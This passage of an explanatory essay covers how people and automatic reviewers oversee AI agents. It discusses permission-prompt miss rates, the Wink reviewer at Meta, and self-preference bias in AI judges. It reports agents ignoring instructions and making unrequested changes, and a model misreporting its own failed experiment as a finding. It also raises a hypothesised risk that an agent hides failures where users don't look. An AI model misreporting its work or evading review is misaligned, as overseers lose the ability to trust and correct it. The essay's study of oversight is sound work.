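| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% | 29%, 2% |

These miss rates are far higher than those in Anthropic's tests, probably in part because the actions were different. An unauthorized action can look ordinary, whereas Anthropic's testers faced obviously dangerous commands. Stronger models from the same companies did not solve the problem. With Claude Code, the stronger model missed fewer actions only because it refused to give a verdict, and Claude Code blocks an action when it receives no verdict.

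*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests this ability by presenting the same operation with different permissions from the user. Results depended heavily on the model. In one set of 24 pairs of cases, Qwen3.5-9B judged both cases correctly in only four pairs, while the larger Qwen3.5-27B did so in 23. Models can apparently make the distinction, but only if someone states the permission.

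### The case for supporting the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of current agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them, and that developers should give overseers' needs the same priority as the agents' capabilities. On this view, a tester missing a dangerous command after 50 prompts is evidence that the prompts are poorly suited to human attention.

The researchers also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies train and evaluate agents partly on users' reactions. A tired user approves a plan because it reads well, and the company counts the approval as a success. The next version of the agent then produces plans that are even easier to skim, so users examine them even less. An agent that could predict which parts of its work the user won't inspect might also confine its failures to those parts. The researchers present this as a risk and have not measured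 it, and the skill-loss studies don't test it either.

Their remedies fall into six groups, and some need an employer to carry them out.

| Group | Example from Mitchell and colleagues | Possible version for the household |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Record your own view before you see the agent's recommendation | List the losses that matter before seeing any quotes |
| Design of decisions | Review a complete batch of related changes together | Look at old and new contracts side by side |
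| Monitoring the overseer | Plant known errors, or watch for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant | An occasional exercise with last year's policy |
| Training | Regularly do the task without AI | Compare two policies by hand once a year |
| Workload | Breaks, rotation and shifts | Two adults take turns |
| Roles | Choose a competent overseer who does not gain from approving | Seldom possible, because the user wants the job finished |

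Mitchell and colleagues do not test the combination. Some parts have evidence from elsewhere. For example, monitoring improved after ten minutes of manual work. Tracking review time also has some support, since the programmers who fixed silent defects spent nearly twice as long as those who missed them. But the researchers warn that such tracking is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without checking any better. Users may also dislike designs that make them think harder.

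The main reply to the call for more human involvement is that people don't have enough attention to review every action. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to think about each, reviewing them all takes an hour and 40 minutes a day. A household that delegated its paperwork to save an evening a month would spend less time doing the paperwork itself.

Mitchell and colleagues largely accept this. They call expert attention a scarce resource, and their own list includes automatic checks and limits within which the agent can act freely. They agree that better tools are necessary but dispute that tools are enough, because a person who is tired or has lost the relevant knowledge cannot make good use of an explanation, and the explanation may be wrong.

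The practical disagreement is about how to use the attention that an automatic check saves. Removing 200 prompts a day also removes 200 chances to look at the work, although most of them were nearly worthless. Anthropic's data are a good reason to stop asking users about routine commands, but not to stop showing a household its new insurance contract.

### Automatic reviewers of ordinary work

Most of an assistant's mistakes are more ordinary than dangerous commands. In *Wink* (2026), Nanda, Khan and colleagues describe a reviewer at Meta that looks for these ordinary mistakes in coding agents' work. They first used an AI model to classify about 43,000 records of agents' work from a five-week period, and it found misbehavior in 29 percent of them.

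| Misbehavior | Share of records |
|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 16.0% |
| Repeatedly used a tool incorrectly | 14.0% |
| Made changes nobody requested | 6.6% |
| Got stuck in a loop | 5.2% |

Wink checks an agent's work at regular intervals while the agent keeps working. If it finds a problem, it adds a correction to the agent's instructions, such as telling it to use the review tool the user had asked for. The agent recovered in 91 percent of cases with one correction and 79 percent of cases with several.

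Those figures overstate Wink's effect. Another AI model decided whether the agent had recovered, and some agents recovered before the correction reached them. Recovery also meant only that the agent stopped that misbehavior and made progress over the next 15 steps, so the finished code could still have been wrong.

Wink's effect is clearer from two comparisons with agents that received no corrections. Its detector found misbehavior in 18.6 percent of its examinations when Wink only monitored the agents and in 15.1 percent when it also corrected them. In a 15-day trial that split Meta's users into two equal groups, programmers with Wink intervened 4.2 percent less often per session. The improvement is real but much smaller than one would expect from a recovery rate of 91 percent.

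Programmers may have intervened less because the agent made fewer mistakes or because the remaining ones were harder to see, so the drop in interventions does not show whether silent errors became less common. Nanda and colleagues built their categories from work that users had marked with a "Dislike," so the reviewer looks for the kinds of problems that somebody had already noticed.

Users also can't see Wink's corrections, which spares them interruptions but hides evidence of the assistant's habits. If a reviewer at home stopped the assistant from choosing the cheapest policy three times in one year, the user would want to know before the next renewal, and a line in the monthly summary would be enough.

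### Models that prefer model-written work

Wink looks for fairly definite problems, while judging whether finished work is good enough is more open-ended. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its employees. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in an earlier round of the same project, models fell short on tasks that required broader judgment, such as interpreting results.

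That round also produced an example of a model failing to recognize its own mistake. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to respond, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A reviewer who read only the report would see an interesting result. To recognize the mistake, the reviewer would have to ask how the experiment was set up.

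A reviewing model may also favor its own work, though researchers disagree. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) finds that models judging medical answers favor their own even when they don't know who wrote them. Showing or hiding the authors' names changed the bias by only about 8 percent. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds the same preference in models grading against a list of criteria. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds no detectable extra preference for a model's own text, and suggests that models favor model-written text in general.

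If each model favors its own work, a household could have another company's model check the assistant. But if different models favor the same qualities in writing, the second model may also rate a tidy but mistaken summary highly, and its approval would be weak evidence that the summary is correct.

Precise instructions seem to reduce a model's preference for its own work. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested four models on revising text to meet requirements that a program could verify, and found little or no such preference. An AI reviewer is therefore probably more reliable when asked "Does this policy pay for flood damage?" than when asked "Is this a good policy?" The user still has to decide to ask about flood damage.

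### Mistakes that depend on the user's wishes

A second AI system could catch many mistakes in the household's insurance without knowing much about the household. It needs an instruction from the user to catch others, and some require facts that the user has never written down.

| Mistake | What a checker needs to recognize it |
|---|---|
| The assistant pays the premium twice | The bank record |
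| The new policy starts a week after the old one ends | The two policies |
| The policy drops flood cover after the user asked to keep it | The two policies and the instruction |
| The policy drops flood cover and the user has never mentioned floods | The two policies, and the user's answer about whether it matters |
| The assistant signs a two-year contract although the family plans to move in spring | The family's plans |
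| The assistant returns to an insurer that once treated the user badly over a claim | The user's memory of the claim |

An automatic checker would probably catch the first three mistakes more reliably than the user, who may get bored comparing every clause each year. The last two would look like good work to any outsider, however capable. A reviewer that values savings may even praise a longer contract at a lower price.

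The renewal in the original example belongs in the fourth row. A checker could find that the policy no longer included flood cover, but could not tell whether this was a mistake. It would have to ask the user, who could answer without knowing where to find the exclusion or even that policies have exclusions.

Choosing which differences to ask about is difficult. If the new policy differs from the old one in 40 clauses, a user who receives 40 questions will soon answer them as carelessly as they answer permission prompts, so the checker has to select a few. It could select by the size of the possible loss, as in the household's schedule. That would bring up floods but miss a small clause that matters a great deal to one household, such as cover for a musical instrument that somebody plays for a living, unless the user had mentioned the instrument.
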